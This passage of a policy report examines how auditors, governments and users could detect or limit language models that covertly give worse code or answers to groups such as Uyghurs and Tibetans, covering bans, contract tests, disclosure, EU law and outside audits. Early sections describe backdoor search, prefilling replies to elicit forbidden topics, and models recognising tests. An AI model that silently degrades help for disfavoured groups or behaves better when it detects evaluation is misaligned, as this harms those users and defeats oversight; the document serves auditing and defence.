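*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that querying a model can't efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, and that such methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Automated searches can help. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) began a model's reply as if it were about to list forbidden topics, then let the model continue. They tested each suggested topic for refusals and used the confirmed ones to search for more. This method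 found the remaining refusals in the compressed copy of Perplexity's R1 1776.

A similar search for silent quality loss would take many more requests. An auditor can detect a refusal with a handful of requests, but needs hundreds of answers for every trigger to detect a gap of a few points in code quality.

The auditor also says openly who the client is, in a new conversation, so the audit can't detect worse help for residents whose ethnicity the model infers from months of stored conversations. The auditor could invent long conversation histories that differ only in details such as a home town or relatives in Xinjiang, but these might not resemble real ones.

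A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models conversations from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each major American developer did best. This shows that models can often recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. Using real requests from the city's logs should make the audit harder to recognise, but the auditor can't be sure that the model treats it as ordinary work.

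Even an accurate result can soon be out of date. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the city runs the weights on its own servers, the model changes only when the city changes it. If it rents access from a provider, it can rerun 50 of the audit's 240 tasks every month, but this would detect only fairly large changes.

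## Which policies could detect or limit unequal help?

Governments that distrust a Chinese model usually ban it from their own computers, which they can do without knowing whether it helps some groups less than others. Contract terms, disclosure rules and outside audits require more work from buyers and developers, but some of them would show whether the help is unequal.

### Banning a developer

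In early 2025, the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* barred state employees from using DeepSeek's applications on state equipment and required anyone who had installed one to delete it by 12 February. Parts of the Pentagon also acted early, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

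The US government went further with Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which the Department of Homeland Security dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order, civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that contractors and subcontractors must comply too. An agency with a compelling reason can ask for an exception within 60 days. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended four weeks before the department published the order.

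The order rests on a 2018 law about risky suppliers. A federal council reviews public and non-public information and recommends which suppliers to exclude, and they have few ways to challenge the result (Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025)). The first company excluded was Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm shut out of purchases by US intelligence agencies (PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*).

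The department's reasons concern data and security. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state broad access to them, and the models may contain malware. Bot Mutiny does not list unequal treatment of particular groups as a risk.

Unlike any test, a ban protects an agency from a model's undetected faults, which matters because silent quality loss is hard to detect. But this protection is mostly limited to government agencies. The order doesn't bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), so a Uyghur association in Virginia can still hire a web designer who uses DeepSeek.

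The order also does not cover Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the model with the most evidence against it, so an agency can fully comply and keep using the model.

Agencies will also struggle to find every product that the order covers. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) calls third-party products a major tracking problem. The order might even bar an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron, if training it partly on examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models counts as development "using DeepSeek implementations". Otherwise, DeepSeek's behavior can still reach an agency through another company's model.

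### Should the ban be wider?

Booz Allen wants the US government to ban Chinese models from all its agencies and from critical infrastructure such as power grids. It compares them to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to replace for billions of dollars. Code from AI models spreads faster and is harder to trace, so Booz Allen expects a late ban to cost far more. It also argues that a ban would be fair because China doesn't approve American frontier models for use there.

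The comparison with Huawei is a decent argument for acting early if the risk is as serious as Booz Allen believes. The fairness argument is about relations between two governments and has no bearing on whether a ban would get anyone better help.

The main objection to a wider ban is that a model's country of origin predicts its behaviour only roughly. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, did best on security in Booz Allen's own test, while the French Mistral Medium almost always denied the camps in Xinjiang when asked in Chinese. A ban by country would remove Kimi and keep Mistral. Supporters can reply that Kimi's result covers one version and eight tasks, and that Chinese content rules will still apply to Moonshot when it trains the next version. That is a fair reason for a buyer who can't test models to prefer some countries over others, but a weak reason to reject a model that has passed a good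 test. Booz Allen partly accepts this, since its advice to private companies allows foreign models if someone independent has tested them and the company controls them by contract and keeps monitoring them.

A wide ban would also be expensive. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that he thinks demand for Chinese models comes mainly from the high prices American companies charge for their best ones. Chinese officials object for other reasons. The foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*), and the commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in a Chinese state newspaper).

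Because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, banning them would also push buyers towards closed models, which outsiders can't examine as closely. Users would lose some independence, since nobody can withdraw weights they have downloaded, but a closed model can be taken offline. Fortune reports that a US export-control directive on 12 June forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

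### Congressional inquiries

The House inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) mentions censorship but focuses mostly on data security and on Chinese companies copying American models. The chairmen accuse companies like Airbnb of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By July they had also written to DoorDash and were examining how developers trained the models and how companies repackage them (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

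Congress can get records that outside testers can't, such as a company's own tests and its reasons for choosing a model. Neither announcement mentions tests of how an assistant treats different customers. The committees could easily ask Airbnb to send its assistant the same refund request under a Uyghur, a Tibetan and a Portuguese name, a few hundred times each, and report how often each name got the refund.

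A company under investigation may drop a model to avoid trouble, regardless of its test results. The two committees published different versions of a key sentence in the DoorDash letter. In the Homeland Security Committee's version, federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, while in the version from the House Select Committee on China, it should "reduce" that reliance. A company that reads the second version has little reason to spend money testing whether its model is fair.

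### Tests in purchasing contracts

A buyer can require paired-prompt tests before it signs a contract and after every update. The US Energy Department's AI clause already calls for such tests but leaves the details open. A stronger clause would specify the groups to compare, the sample size and the largest acceptable gap in help between groups.

It would also specify whether the buyer must prove a breach or the vendor must prove compliance. Suppose a contract allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points, about 20% of programs normally fail, and the vendor tests 100 independent programs per client. The measured gap then has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. If the buyer has to prove a breach, this small test favors the vendor, because it would miss even a true gap of 10 points more often than not. If the vendor has to show that the gap is below 5 points, it would have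 to pay for a bigger test, because the true gap could be as large as 11 points even if the measured gap were zero.

Frequent updates create another problem, because each new test can raise a false alarm. If the vendor updates a perfectly fair model every month and the buyer checks one group each time at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The contract could require a second test with new tasks after any alarm, and count only a second failure as a breach. That cuts the chance of a false breach to about 3% a year, but it also makes real gaps harder to prove. If each test has an 80% chance of finding a gap, the chance that both find it is 64%.

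Computing costs are unlikely to prevent such audits. If each program costs ten cents, the 14,400 programs in the Swedish city's audit cost $1,440. Writing 240 good tasks and the accompanying attacks costs much more, but cities could share them.

Companies may object that such terms give officials another way to punish them for their models' politics. The worry is reasonable because the American rules on ideological neutrality are so vague. A paired test is much less open to this abuse because it compares a model's work for one group with the same model's work for another. A tester can check whether a Taiwanese club's website is as secure as a Portuguese club's without deciding what a neutral answer about Taiwan would be.

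A purchasing test will still miss groups that the buyer didn't think of, and it does nothing for people who use the model elsewhere. A vendor could also train its model to do well for the clients named in the contract. To prevent that, the buyer can draw the clients and tasks from a larger pool after the vendor has delivered the model.

### Naming the base model

Anysphere released its coding model Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi, and disclosed this later, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Until then, customers had no reason to look up tests of Kimi.

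The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the rule as a way to discourage their use without banning them. In November it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

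A label required only on Chinese models serves as a warning about China but gives customers no information about how a model behaves. Requiring every product to name its base model and version, whatever the country of origin, would be more useful. A US bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes closer to this. It would make developers of large models publish information about their training data and testing, and Alston & Bird explain that products built on those models would have to link to it. The bill has no new penalties and exempts fully open-source models, according to ConductAtlas. If that exemption covers models with public weights but secret training data, the bill leaves out Qwen and DeepSeek, on which many unlabelled products depend. In September, senators were also moving to make certain AI companies disclose more, with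 the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the requirement (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Even with a complete label, a buyer has to test the product, because products with the same base can behave quite differently, as Leybovich's decision models did.

Developers could also disclose which governments' content rules they trained a model to follow. US agencies can already ask their vendors about this, but the answers go only to the agency. A Chinese company might not be free to reveal private instructions from officials, but it could still state that it trained a model to pass the national standard. That standard is public, so buyers would then know which subjects to test.

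### European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Developers of these systems have to check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. In the Swedish city, a system that decides benefit claims would be high-risk, but a chatbot that explains how to apply or a coding assistant probably wouldn't be.

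Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to document each model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes a form on which a developer names any earlier model it modified, but the form is for regulators and business customers. Models under free open-source licences are exempt from much of the documentation unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". A company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few customer-service companies would come close to that.

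Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess systemic risks. Under the code, they must always consider four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They should look for others too, including risks to fundamental rights, and the code lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies to keep in mind. A developer could treat unequal help as a systemic risk, but the code doesn't clearly require this.

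Anti-discrimination law protects some politically sensitive groups better than others. The EU's Racial Equality Directive (2000) bans discrimination by ethnic origin in services offered to the public, which covers Uyghurs and Tibetans. The EU's directive on religion and belief applies only to work, so a Falun Gong association that gets bad code has to rely on national law, such as Sweden's Discrimination Act, which covers religion in services. A Hong Kong democracy group is least protected because its claim depends on political opinion, which Dutch equal-treatment law covers but the Swedish act does not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions political opinion, but it mainly binds public bodies.

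People outside the group may also receive worse help. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters six metres up in a mostly Roma district. The court held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the Racial Equality Directive, because she suffered from the same measure. A Swedish contractor who gets insecure code because the client is Uyghur could make a similar argument, although it would be new for AI. The directive leaves each country to decide whether to protect organisations that suffer because of their members' ethnicity.

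A complainant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Once there are facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none, and a well-run paired-prompt test could supply those facts. Deciding whom to sue is harder. If the city downloaded the weights, it has no contract with Alibaba, and a claim would more likely be against the city or its supplier. This gives the city a reason to test the model before using it, though it may seem unfair to hold the city responsible for a model it didn't train.

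### Outside auditors

Governments already have institutes that could run these tests. America's CAISI has measured how often DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its published evaluation did not compare how well the models helped different clients. Britain's AI Security Institute studies dangerous capabilities, among other things. When the government gave the institute that name in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

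Companies have also promised more outside scrutiny. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. All six companies are American, so the accord doesn't directly cover Qwen or DeepSeek, but Nvidia's auditor could check what Nemotron picked up from them.

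Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its employees. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

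None of these arrangements is known to include a test of whether a model helps different groups equally well. METR's recent reports on Anthropic covered catastrophic risk and the speed of AI research. People with this kind of access could measure a gap between groups, and they might also be able to search the fine-tuning data for examples that pair a group's name with refusals or bad code, which no outsider can do for DeepSeek-R1. A company's right to redact matters less here than in weapons research, because a table of failure rates by client contains no trade secrets.

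### When the auditor is a government

An American institute that finds propaganda in a Chinese model is doing what the White House asked it to do. China's industry ministry had a similar interest when its platform warned users about Claude Code. Governments can also have disputes with their own companies, and would then have a use for a bad audit result. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, for example, advises US federal contractors to list every way they use Anthropic's technology in case the government formally excludes it.

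An auditor with a stake in the result can still be right, as CAISI seems to have been about the direction of bias in DeepSeek's models. But readers can be confident of this only because other people ran their own tests, and far fewer such tests have looked at code quality.

Several auditors with different interests could each write a share of the tasks and run the full set. Suppose an American institute, a Chinese university, a European consumer group and a Uyghur organisation contribute 60 tasks each. If a gap in help appears in all four sets, one auditor's slanted tasks can't explain it. If it appears only in the American set, readers should examine that set before they blame the model. Each set alone would often be too small to detect a gap of 5 points, so the auditors should draw their main conclusion from all 240 tasks. A Chinese university might decline to take part, but its researchers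 could still rerun the published tasks and dispute the results.

Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make later results look too good. The auditors can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret until the test is over. Before the test, they publish a hash of the task file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. When they release the tasks, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the auditors didn't swap tasks after seeing the results. If the file also includes the planned comparisons, readers can tell whether a headline figure was the main result or only the most striking of 121 results.

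### What users can do

The easiest precaution is to leave the client's name out of the prompt. A programmer can ask for a website for "an association" and add the name by hand afterwards. This avoids the problem if the name is what makes the model write worse code. It doesn't work for a coding agent that can read the name in the project's files, or for a text that has to be about Uyghurs.

Someone should try to break into the finished software, whichever model wrote the code. Two of the worst flaws found in tests of Chinese models are easy to check for, even without security training. The user can log out and try to open the admin page, then create two accounts and try to open one account's private records from the other. Automatic scanners are a poor substitute, since the one in Hirundo's study missed nearly all the apps that were compromised by real attacks.

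A second model can also review the code. Suppose 30 of 100 programs for a disfavoured group contain a serious flaw, compared with 20 for a neutral client. A reviewer that catches 70% of flaws for everyone leaves 9 and 6 flawed programs, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the flaws in the group's code, 12 flawed programs remain and the gap is 6 points. The second model should therefore come from a different developer and use a different base model, which is another reason to make companies disclose the base. For political facts, the user can compare the two models' answers and check any disagreement against an original source.

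Users can report a bad answer to the provider or to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. In the EU, anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national regulator. Most reports will probably be about refusals. A single report is weak evidence of unequal treatment, but fifty reports about the same kind of client would help an auditor decide where to look.

These precautions rely on the people who get worse help to do the work, and a small exile group may have nobody to do it. The Swedish city is better placed to do this work. It could start with a purchasing test, which needs no new law, and share the results with local associations.

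| Option | Existing example | What it could catch or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | US order against DeepSeek | Any fault of the banned models, measured or not, in government use | Private use, and similar faults in other models |
| Congressional inquiry | Letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash | Undisclosed use of a model, and a company's own test results | Gaps that nobody has measured |
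| Purchasing test | Energy Department clause | A gap for the chosen groups, before purchase or after an update | Groups and tasks outside the test |
| Disclosure | House bill on large models | A known problem in a product's base model | Changes that the vendor made, and secret instructions |
| EU law | Racial Equality Directive | Worse service because of ethnic origin | In many countries, worse service because of political opinion |
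| Outside audit | CAISI; METR at Anthropic | Gaps and, with enough access, their causes | Whatever the auditor isn't asked to test |
| User checks | Attacks on finished apps; a second model | Flaws in a particular program or answer | Whether other clients get better help |
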